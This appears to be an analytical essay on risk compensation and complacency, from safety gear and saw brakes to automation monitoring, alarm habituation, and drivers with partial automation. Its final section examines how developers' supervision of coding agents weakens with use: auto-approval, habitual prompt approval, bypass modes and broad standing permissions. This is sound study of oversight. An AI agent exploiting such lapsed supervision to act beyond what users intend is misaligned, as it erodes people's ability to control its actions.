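One experiment also contradicts the first condition. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted participants with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Nobody told them the helmet was for protection, and the laboratory tasks posed no danger to the head. The helmet wearers still took more risks than the cap wearers. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet brought ideas of safety to mind without participants being aware of it. Many findings about unconscious priming have failed to replicate, so this one probably shouldn't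 overturn Hedlund's condition by itself.

The conditions also leave out whether the device works. In a five-year comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones, drivers hit 177 pedestrians on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. Many more people used the painted crossings, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Paint can't stop a car, so if it makes pedestrians feel safer without making drivers slow down, any extra boldness only adds risk.

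### Loggers' gear and nail-gun triggers

Injury figures for tools in everyday use already include the effect of any bolder behaviour that protection encourages. They are therefore a better guide to a protective device's net effect than behaviour in the laboratory, as long as the people being compared are otherwise similar.

*The protective influence of logger's safety equipment* (1983) reports a postal survey of 1,200 loggers. In the previous year, 27% of power-saw operators had at least one near-accident in which their equipment prevented an injury. Safety boots prevented injuries most often, followed by helmets and leg protectors. In half of the near-accidents with a chain saw, the padding stopped the chain, and in 10% the chain cut through the equipment.

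The loggers estimated that without the equipment, each of these incidents would have kept them off work for 15 days, which averages about four days a year per operator (27% × 15). Some of the incidents may have happened only because the loggers felt protected. Even if half did, the equipment still prevented about two days of absence a year per operator, and those extra incidents caused no injury. The survey couldn't count injuries to loggers who took more risks because they felt protected, and its estimates of lost time are guesses.

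Nail guns provide better evidence because researchers followed injury rates for years. Most nail guns have a contact trigger, which lets the worker hold the trigger down and fire a nail each time the nose of the gun touches something. This is fast, but the gun will also fire if the nose touches a hand or a co-worker. With a sequential trigger, the worker must first press the nose against the wood and then pull the trigger for each nail. People naturally carry the gun with a finger on the trigger because it balances there, and a sequential trigger makes that habit much less dangerous.

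For *Prevention of Traumatic Nail Gun Injuries in Apprentice Carpenters* (2008), Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues surveyed apprentices in and around St. Louis each year about their injuries, their training and their hours with each kind of nail gun trigger. They continued the surveys in *Continued progress in the prevention of nail gun injuries among apprentice carpenters* (2010) and *Musculoskeletal Concerns Do Not Justify Failure to Use Safer Sequential Trigger* (2015). The table gives injuries per 10,000 hours of tool use, excluding people shot by a co-worker.

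| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2010–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact trigger | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Sequential trigger | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No training | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Some training | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In every period, the contact trigger carried roughly twice the injury risk of the safer trigger. Adjusting for training and experience hardly changed this in the early years, but reduced the excess risk to 70% in the last period (95% interval 10% to 160%). The 2008 figures are based on only 18 injuries. These comparisons already include the effect of any bolder behaviour with the safer trigger, so such behaviour clearly didn't cancel the benefit.

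Nobody assigned the triggers at random. Contractors usually buy the guns, and one who pays for safer triggers may also run a safer site. Injury rates fell among users of both triggers, so something besides the triggers was improving too. A sequential trigger also fires more slowly, so its safety advantage is smaller per nail than per hour. The difference in speed may not be large, however. A New Jersey contractor who switched told NIOSH, the American research agency for workplace safety, that the switch added a few hours to the work on each house.

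Hedlund's fourth condition helps to explain why the triggers worked. A carpenter with a sequential trigger may feel safer, but the mechanism prevents rapid firing by bumping the gun along the wood. According to eLCOSH's *Nail Guns*, the two triggers look identical. The resemblance should limit compensation, but it also creates a new danger for someone who gets used to the safer gun and then picks up the other kind.

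### Saw guards and saws that stop themselves

For decades, the guard on American table saws was a plastic cover attached to a metal plate behind the blade. *Petition for Performance Standards for Table Saws* (2006), a staff report from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, explains that users had to remove the assembly to cut a groove partway through the wood. Petitioners for a new rule added that the guard blocked the view, got in the way of narrow cuts and was hard to put back. A woodworker could therefore have sensible reasons for taking the guard off and leaving it off.

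From 2010, the industry's voluntary standard required a better guard, made in separate pieces and attached to a riving knife, a curved plate that keeps the cut wood from pinching the blade. Injuries did not fall as people replaced their old saws, though they should have if the design had worked as hoped. In *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), CPSC estimated 30,100 blade injuries treated in emergency departments in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. The rate per saw in use showed no significant trend either.

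An earlier CPSC study had estimated that the risk was seven times as high on saws with the old guard. This is very hard to reconcile with the flat totals. By 2021, most saws in use had the new design. Even if only half had it, and their risk was a seventh as high, injuries should have fallen by 43%, to about 17,000. The margins of error are wide, but the interval for 2021 starts at 24,100. People might have been using their saws much more by then, but CPSC did not measure use. It seems more likely that the sevenfold estimate was wrong, perhaps because the people who bought new saws were also more careful.

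Users also removed the new guards. Manufacturers analysed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015, and 35% involved saws with the new guard. In over half of those cases, the user had removed it before the injury. As with the hospital patients, we don't know how often uninjured users did the same. But the figures do show that a sound device can fail to reduce injuries because users remove it, even if it doesn't make them feel overprotected.

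A blade brake doesn't require the user to keep anything in place. In the best-known version, made by SawStop, the saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. A finger touching the blade changes the signal and triggers the brake, and the blade's momentum then pulls the blade below the table. When CPSC staff moved an artificial finger into the blade at one metre per second, the cut was 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep. SawStop reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury.

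Those activations show what happens when someone touches the blade, but not whether people touch it more often because they trust the brake. Several woodworkers warned the Commission of this "false sense of security". The Commission replied that it couldn't predict whether users would take less care, but that people would still fear an amputation if the brake failed, and wouldn't want even a small cut.

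The reply is speculative, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion. CPSC assumed that the brake would cut the cost of blade injuries by 90%. Users would then have to touch the blade ten times as often to lose the whole benefit. Even if the brake removed only 70% of the cost, they would have to touch it more than three times as often. Compensation can cancel anti-lock brakes much more easily because the expected benefit was so small to begin with. (The same would apply to automatic checks on an agent, if they stopped most of the dangerous commands.)

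In 2023, the Commission proposed to require every new table saw to limit such a cut to 3.5 millimetres. It estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year and bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion, although the cheapest saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more. On 29 September 2025, it withdrew the proposal (Federal Register, 2025), 22 years after the petition that started the process.

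CPSC withdrew the rule mainly because of concerns about cost and competition. Under new leadership, it objected to rules that "diminish consumer choice" or favour foreign competitors, and it later said the decision prevented a monopoly based on a single patented technology. The 2023 proposal had already addressed that objection by limiting the depth of the cut and letting manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. It also named three firms that had sold such saws, though one, Bosch, no longer sold its model in the United States after losing a patent case. The National Consumers League opposed dropping the rule and put the toll at nearly 55,000 injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*. The withdrawal was a political decision about who should pay for safer saws, and it isn't evidence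 that the brakes fail or make users careless.

### Training, warnings and remedies that need no attention

Some woodworkers told the Commission that better training would reduce injuries more than new machinery would. Robson and colleagues (2012) reviewed randomised trials of workplace safety training and found strong evidence that it changes what workers do, but too little evidence to tell whether it reduces injuries. Leonard Evans found no sign that driver education reduces crashes. Holders of an American racing licence, who were presumably skilled drivers, had more crashes on ordinary roads than similar drivers without one, though they may simply have been people who liked to drive fast.

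Nail-gun training looks more successful. In 2007, apprentices with both classroom and hands-on training had 1.3 injuries per 10,000 hours, compared with 3.7 for those with neither. These apprentices were new to the tool, and we would expect training to help beginners most. The surveys can't show whether it would still help after ten years of routine use.

Lipscomb and colleagues also calculated how many injuries each remedy could still prevent. If a share P of tool hours carries R times the risk of the rest, removing the extra risk prevents this share of all injuries:

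P(R − 1) / (1 + P(R − 1))

In 2008, apprentices used contact triggers for 39% of their hours, and the risk of injury was 2.1 times as high during those hours, so replacing the triggers would have prevented 30% of injuries. Lack of training also roughly doubled the risk, but it applied to only about 10% of hours, so training everyone would have prevented 9%. Replacing the triggers would have prevented more injuries because most apprentices were already trained, not because training was less effective for each person.

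Training and warnings also depend on people remembering them at the right moment. CPSC makes this point about warnings, noting that users may be tired, stressed or under pressure from others. A removable guard similarly depends on the user to refit it after cutting each groove. Loggers' padding, sequential triggers and blade brakes protect people even when they aren't paying attention, and the evidence for them is better than the evidence for remedies that rely on vigilance.

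These devices need attention once, from whoever buys the equipment. In the St. Louis surveys, the sequential trigger's share of nailing hours reached 61% in 2008 and then fell to 53% in 2010–13. By then, three-quarters of the apprentices who built houses could get a gun with this safer trigger, but only a little over a third had an employer who required it.

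## Attention to machines that rarely fail

A blade brake works even if the sawyer is distracted. But automation often leaves people to watch a machine work and step in when something goes wrong, and that job consists almost entirely of paying attention.

### From operating to watching

If a driver steering by hand looks away, the car starts to drift within a few seconds, and the driver notices and corrects it. When the car steers itself, the driver can look away for thirty seconds and the car will usually stay in its lane. The driver may not learn that looking away is a bad habit until the system fails, perhaps months later.

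Watchers also miss information that operators pick up as they work. Someone who pumps fuel between tanks by hand knows roughly how full they are, while someone watching an automatic pump has to look at the gauge.

To catch a failure, a watcher has to look while there is still time, recognise that something is wrong, and then act. The catch rate, c, is therefore the product of three probabilities:

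c = P(looks in time) × P(recognises the failure, having looked) × P(acts, having recognised it)

Someone who succeeds at each of the three steps 90% of the time catches 73% of failures. If their chance of looking in time drops to 50%, they catch only 41%, even if they recognise trouble as well as before. Experience could therefore lower the share of failures someone catches by making them less likely to look in time, even as it improves their judgement.

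### Steady automation and changeable automation

Pilots and safety researchers discussed complacency long before anyone had measured it. NASA's system for classifying aviation incidents had a category for it, defined roughly as a lapse in vigilance caused by an unjustified belief that all was well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency made people miss failures.

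The same group had already described the method in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel to keep two tanks at the right level, and watched four meters whose pointers sometimes moved out of range. The first two jobs were manual, but a computer routine handled the meters. It normally detected a fault, lit a red light and fixed the problem within four seconds. When the routine missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

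Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The routine caught 14 of them in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the researchers switched the routine off for the last two blocks.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. After the fourth block, people with the changeable routine caught more than 80% of the faults the routine missed, while people with the steady routine still caught few. When the routine stopped working altogether, people with the steady routine improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

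The comparison was between steady and changeable automation, so it doesn't show that people neglect machines that rarely fail. With the steady routine, participants had two faults to catch per block in the more reliable version and seven in the less reliable one, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. People with the less reliable steady routine did worse than people with the changeable one, even though they had more practice, with 70 faults to catch over the first ten blocks compared with 45.

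The researchers base their explanation on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that meeting it again in the same form strengthens that view. People would not form a fixed view of a routine whose performance kept changing. This seems plausible, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of reliability itself. The "high" reliability here was also one miss in eight, or a failure every five minutes, which few people would call reliable.

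The other two jobs mattered a great deal. Participants knew that the routine was imperfect, but the researchers had also told them to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks. In the 1993 paper, which covers two experiments with 40 people, Parasuraman and colleagues report that when watching the meters was their only job, participants caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. Because people usually automate a task so that they can do something else, the result with three jobs is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

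### One failure in three sessions

We can't learn how people watch a machine that fails once a month by studying one that fails every five minutes. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) studied rarer failures in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and in one test they had a single failure to catch over three sessions.

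People were much worse at catching failures when the system was realistically reliable, and they got worse as they gained experience with it. They also did worse when the displays took more mental effort to check. Parasuraman's group had seen a hint of this in a companion experiment, where people noticed half of the odd movements in an automated tracking system but only a quarter of those in an automated fuel system, which was harder to follow.

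Bailey (2004) reported in a dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, that people who trusted automation more, and who said they used it more often, were worse at monitoring it. Trust also rose with the system's reliability, so some of it was presumably deserved. The correlation between trust and poorer monitoring therefore doesn't by itself show that trusting people were making a mistake.

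This is the best laboratory support for the idea that familiarity with a reliable machine makes people less attentive. But testing each person on a single failure makes the measurement imprecise. If 40 people each faced one failure and 20 caught it, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 35% to 65%. The participants also had only three laboratory sessions of experience, which is closer to a new worker's experience than to that of someone ten years into the job.

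According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both novices and experts become complacent, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

### Searching for things that are hardly ever there

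Airport screeners and radiologists search image after image for something most of the images don't contain. They may miss it even when they are looking directly at the screen.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in images somewhat like the ones baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" start to give up each search sooner.

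Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. The twenty young adults searched 1,400 displays for a tool, such as a hammer or a drill, among toys, birds, clothes and vegetables. The table gives the share of targets missed. Its last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the number of missed targets per 1,000 displays.

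| Displays containing a tool | Missed, with corrections allowed | Missed, without corrections | Missed tools per 1,000 displays, without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 19 |
| 2% | 10% | 31% | 6 |

Without corrections, people were three times as likely to miss a rare tool as a common one. But there were far fewer rare tools, so misses per display fell by almost 90%. So people can become much less vigilant towards a rare danger and still miss fewer dangers overall.

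Half of the participants started with frequent targets and half with rare ones, and the order made no systematic difference. People who had already worked through 1,000 displays with hardly any targets found frequent targets about as well as people who began with them. People seem to adjust within minutes when targets become rarer or more common, so this doesn't look like carelessness that builds up with familiarity.

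The corrections show that people had often seen the tool but pressed the wrong key. People who could correct their answers initially missed 27% of the rare targets, and corrections reduced this to 10%. In the group that couldn't, people answered about a quarter of a second faster on the displays before a miss than on those before a success. They also slowed down after a miss, though nobody had told them they were wrong.

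Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves. But the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, and with ten people in the group, the test could easily have failed to detect a real increase of that size. Their advice to give people a second chance is sound either way, since this takes little effort if the error is still reversible. A second chance would not help with a mistake that takes effect at once.

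They also doubt that radiologists make the same kind of hasty error. A radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while participants in the experiment spent under three seconds on each display. A study of radiologists also found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. Airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag, which is much closer to the pace of the experiment.

Detection gets far worse when targets become even rarer. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The research paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in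 frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

At those rates, lower vigilance could cancel nearly all of the benefit of greater safety. Suppose one type of item appears in 1% of bags and players miss 8% of them, while another appears in 0.1% and they miss 73%. In 100,000 bags, they would miss 80 of the more common items and 73 of the rarer ones. Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they had hardly ever seen them and didn't know what they looked like, in which case looking for longer wouldn't help much.

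Attempts to fix the problem have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were frequent and telling people whether they had been right. It also led to more false alarms, as would be expected if people had simply become more willing to report a target.

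### When checking less is the right response

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that low detection rates don't prove complacency. Someone watching several things can't look at all of them all the time, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. It also makes sense to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. To show that people were complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have looked and find that they looked less often than that.

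The best rate depends on how often faults occur, what a check costs and how much harm a fault does before someone finds it. Suppose an automated process develops a fault once every 100 hours on average. A check takes one minute and always finds the fault, and each hour that a fault goes unnoticed wastes 50 minutes of work. If someone checks every T hours, the checks take 1/T minutes per hour of operation. A fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so faults waste

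(1/100) × 50 × T/2 = T/4 minutes per hour

The total, 1/T + T/4, is lowest when T is 2, so the best policy is to check every two hours. In general, if a check costs k, faults occur λ times per hour and an unnoticed fault costs h per hour, the best interval is

T = √(2k / λh)

Because of the square root, checking should fall more slowly than the fault rate. If faults become a hundredth as frequent, a sensible person checks a tenth as often.

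| | One fault per 100 hours | One fault per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Average waste per fault | 50 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Waste from faults, per 100 hours of operation | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time spent checking, per 100 hours of operation | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |

With the more reliable process, each fault does ten times as much damage because it runs for longer before anyone notices. The person checking the process did what they should have done, and total waste fell by 90%. But an investigator who looked at only one fault would find that nobody had checked for many hours, and might blame complacency.

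Someone who checked this process only once every 100 hours would be complacent, and would lose 26 minutes per 100 hours to checks and faults instead of 10. Someone who kept to the old two-hour interval would lose even more, about 50 minutes, nearly all of it on checks that found nothing.

The calculation changes when a person has to catch a fault within a fixed time. In Parasuraman's simulation, each fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the meters every 30 seconds could catch only about a third of them. A glance can catch any fault that began in the previous ten seconds. If the chance of catching one is worth the effort of a glance, the best policy is to look every ten seconds. Otherwise, it is never to look. As the machine becomes more reliable, the best rate stays the same until a glance is no longer worth the effort, and then it drops to zero.

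Something like this may explain an odd result in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which models the best way to divide attention in this kind of simulation. In the model, how often people should look doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with steady, highly reliable automation had used less efficient strategies than the others, so Moray and Inagaki's objection doesn't fully excuse them. But their strategies became more efficient over time, and we would expect the reverse if growing complacency had caused the poor performance.

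Bailey and Scerbo's results are open to the same question. People who check a system less after a long run without failures may simply have learned that it rarely fails. To tell whether they checked too little, we would need to know how much harm a missed failure did them compared with the effort of glancing at the display. Experiments with set payoffs avoid this problem. In Roth and colleagues' experiment of this kind, on skipping checks, people checked less than would have maximized their payoff.

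With real machines, the consequences of a missed failure are often unclear or fall on somebody other than the operator. Two reasonable observers watching the same operator could therefore disagree about whether that person is complacent.

### Getting used to alarms and warnings

When a machine sounds a loud alarm, it should not matter that the watcher wasn't looking, as long as people keep reacting to alarms. Habituation is the main reason to doubt that they will.

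Kim and Ahn (2020), in *Using a Virtual Reality-based Experiment Environment to Examine Risk Habituation*, built a virtual road-repair site to observe people getting used to a risk. Participants swept debris from the road with a real broomstick while a street-sweeping vehicle moved back and forth behind them. An alarm sounded each time the vehicle approached, and the researchers recorded how far away the vehicle was when the participant turned to check.

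The study had only three participants, all graduate students with no experience of road work. At first they looked round as soon as they heard the alarm. Over a session of about 20 minutes, all three let the vehicle get closer before they looked. Based on fitted lines, the vehicle's distance when they looked fell by about 10, 14 and 54 centimetres per pass. The student with the steepest decline ignored the vehicle on 10 of 22 passes. Another said that under time pressure he had completely stopped hearing the alarm.

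That last remark describes habituation well, as distinct from a decision to take a risk. But the students also seem to have been making a judgement, since they said they had come to believe the hazards wouldn't hurt them, which was true in virtual reality. A worker on a real road would have more to fear and might stay alert for longer. Kim and Ahn do cite a study of ironworkers in which long tenure was associated with unsafe behaviour. This supports the claim that experienced people take fewer precautions, but it doesn't show that they have more accidents.

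Computer security research provides better evidence over longer periods. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, combined brain scans with eye tracking to follow people's responses to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed.

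Adherence fell more slowly among participants who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, and it was still high after three weeks. Like the changeable routine in the flight simulator, the varied warnings seem to have kept people from responding out of habit. Three weeks is too short to tell whether people eventually get used to the variety too.

Habituation can be useful, because a person who reacted fully to every harmless alarm would get little work done. It becomes dangerous when harmless and serious alarms look alike, because people then learn to ignore both. Coding agents' permission prompts raise the same concern, since they look much the same whether the command is harmless or destructive.

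### A month with a car that steers itself

Partial automation in cars is the best-studied case of ordinary people learning to rely on a machine outside the laboratory. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows for the car in front. Partial automation also steers to keep the car in its lane, but the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers, worked with MIT researchers to follow drivers through their first month with driver-assistance systems (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). According to a summary of the trial, twenty volunteers drove either a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation.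 The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they took both hands off the wheel, used a phone or operated the car's electronics.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the drivers were at first about as likely to be disengaged when using automation as when driving by hand. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start. The change with adaptive cruise control alone was smaller. Once drivers had got used to the automatic steering, the chance of finding them with neither hand on the wheel was over 12 times as high as in manual driving, Reagan says in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). The baseline for that comparison was low, because people rarely let go of the wheel completely when they have to steer.

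This is fairly persuasive evidence of a change in behaviour. If the volunteers had just stopped worrying about being observed, they should have grown equally careless when driving by hand. But the sample was small, especially when split by car. Drivers also choose when to switch automation on, and if they learned to save it for easy stretches of road, part of the increase in disengagement could have been sensible.

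A larger follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), studied 29 volunteers in three groups who used Pilot Assist for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, not all drivers paid as much attention to the road as they were supposed to. Drivers without automation also get distracted, so the researchers compared each group with its own unassisted driving. Volvo updated the car's software during the three years of data collection, so differences between the groups may reflect those updates as well as differences between people.

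### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders that escalate if the driver doesn't respond. IIHS also followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time checked for attention partly by sensing steering wheel movement. They drove more than 19,300 kilometres with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every five kilometres. They responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel (Malay Mail, 2024).

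These drivers learned how to satisfy the sensor. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26%, and drivers took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each warning stopped. According to Quartz, the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64% over the same weeks, which on its own would suggest that the drivers became safer. Only 16 of the warnings went as far as locking the driver out of the system.

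The sensor also measured attention poorly. In about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the car to detect. The car warns a driver who watches the road with still hands, but not one who reads messages and nudges the wheel now and then. Drivers who get many false alarms have good reason to treat the warning as a nuisance to clear.

Designs that let drivers share the steering may work better. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compares drivers used to such systems with drivers used to systems that switch off when the driver tries to steer. The second group was less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in a tricky situation. The two groups owned different cars, and people who like to steer may have chosen cars that let them. Still, it makes sense that people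 would stay more involved if stepping in doesn't switch off the automation.

### Attention and crashes

None of these field trials can show whether drivers crash more as they get used to partial automation. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. The Tesla group drove about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, so at the average rate we would expect 0.02 crashes. Even if familiarity had made driving ten times as dangerous, the group would probably have had none.

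Researchers need insurance or police records to study crashes. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published comparisons of Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that the automation prevented crashes, but they also didn't find the large increase in crashes that the figures on disengagement might lead one to fear.

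A result near zero could mean that the system does little for safety and that the lost attention also does little harm. Or the two effects could be larger and cancel out. Suppose the system steers well enough to produce 30% fewer dangerous moments, and that drivers used to deal with 90% of such moments before they led to a crash. If drivers now deal with only 86%, crashes per mile are almost exactly where they started:

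0.70 × (1 − 0.86) = 0.098, compared with 1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.10

A drop of four percentage points in the catch rate would cancel most of the engineers' gains, but it would be very hard to detect in a trial with 20 or 30 volunteers. By contrast, disengagement could double with almost no change in the catch rate if drivers looked away mainly on empty, straight roads.

To test whether familiarity itself makes these systems more dangerous, researchers would have to compare crashes per mile for drivers in their first month of use and drivers in their third year, on similar roads and with the same software.

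## How developers' supervision of agents changes with use

Companies that sell coding agents can count how often users approve an action, interrupt the agent or turn off its approval prompts. These counts show that people give an agent more freedom the more they use it. It is harder to tell whether they also become careless, because someone who no longer approves each action may be watching the agent in another way.

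### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. It sorts their sessions by how many the user had already completed. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
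| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

The rise in auto-approval is what we would expect if people were growing careless. The Israeli drivers who stopped detaching their radio panels behaved similarly.

Anthropic prefers a different explanation, that users change how they supervise. New users approve each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. This would explain why interruptions also rose.

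But interruptions can rise even while people supervise less. A user who sees prompts can stop the agent by rejecting one, while a user who has turned them off can only interrupt. Suppose a new user sees four prompts per turn and rejects 3% of them. That user rejects at least one prompt in about 11% of turns and interrupts in another 5%. If the same user switches to auto-approval and interrupts 9% of turns, interruptions nearly double, but the share of turns in which the user stops the agent falls from about 16% to 9%.

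Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the common reasons specifically concerned a harmful action.

A user watching an agent has little time to stop an action. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a request leads to about ten actions on average, which leaves perhaps four or five seconds per action. That may be enough time to notice that the agent is working on the wrong file, but a deletion can finish before the user has read the command.

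Among Anthropic employees, reduced supervision looks more like sensible relaxation than carelessness. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Who reaches 750 sessions

The February study was published 152 days after 19 September, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, weekends included. The two ends of Anthropic's curve therefore describe different groups, since the many occasional users among the newcomers are absent from the experienced group.

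That difference could produce the whole rise in auto-approval even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose 20% of newcomers always use auto-approval and the rest never do. The share would reach 40% at 750 sessions if the first group were 2.7 times as likely as the second to get that far. This is plausible because people who don't have to answer prompts can run more sessions. Anthropic could test this by looking at the first 50 sessions of the users who later reached 750.

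The agent was also improving. Users needed time to reach their 750th session, so the experienced users' sessions came later in the period, when newer models were available. Anthropic doubts that better models explain the whole change. The length of the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, without a jump at each release. That fits a gradual build-up of trust, but it would also fit users taking a few weeks to find out what a new model can do.

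The tasks developers give agents have also changed. In its study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. Approving every step is much less practical for a job with hundreds of steps than for a two-line repair. Harder tasks also need more correction, so they could explain some of the extra interruptions.

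Finally, Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Some newcomers would presumably have chosen auto-approval on their first day if they had known about it, so part of the rise may just come from people finding the setting. Since August 2026, most new users have started in auto mode. If Anthropic repeated the study now, newcomers might see fewer prompts than long-standing users who had kept their old settings.

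### Approved commands and rejected plans

By August 2026, Anthropic was more worried that users were approving prompts out of habit. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. It was also announcing auto mode as the new default, so it had a commercial reason to conclude that prompts work poorly.

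The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because automated reviewers approve about as much. OpenAI's Codex has a mode called Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this agent approves around 99% of them. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewing model in Cursor, an AI code editor, blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. Repetition doesn't wear down either reviewer. The three products send different kinds of action for review, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a careful person could also approve about 97%.

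Changes to the product can change the approval rate even if users stay the same. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission systems, cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run unprompted inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Suppose 3 of every 100 prompts should be refused and the sandbox removes 84 of the harmless ones. The approval rate of a user who judges every prompt correctly would fall from 97% to 81%.

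The rejected plans show that people read some of what the agent puts in front of them. But users often have their own view of what to build, so they may reject a harmless plan because it isn't what they wanted. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the agent hasn't started the work. People could therefore read plans and commands equally carefully and still reject far more of the plans.

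Standing permissions are harder to explain away. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a permission prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If these percentages all refer to active users, as they seem to, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

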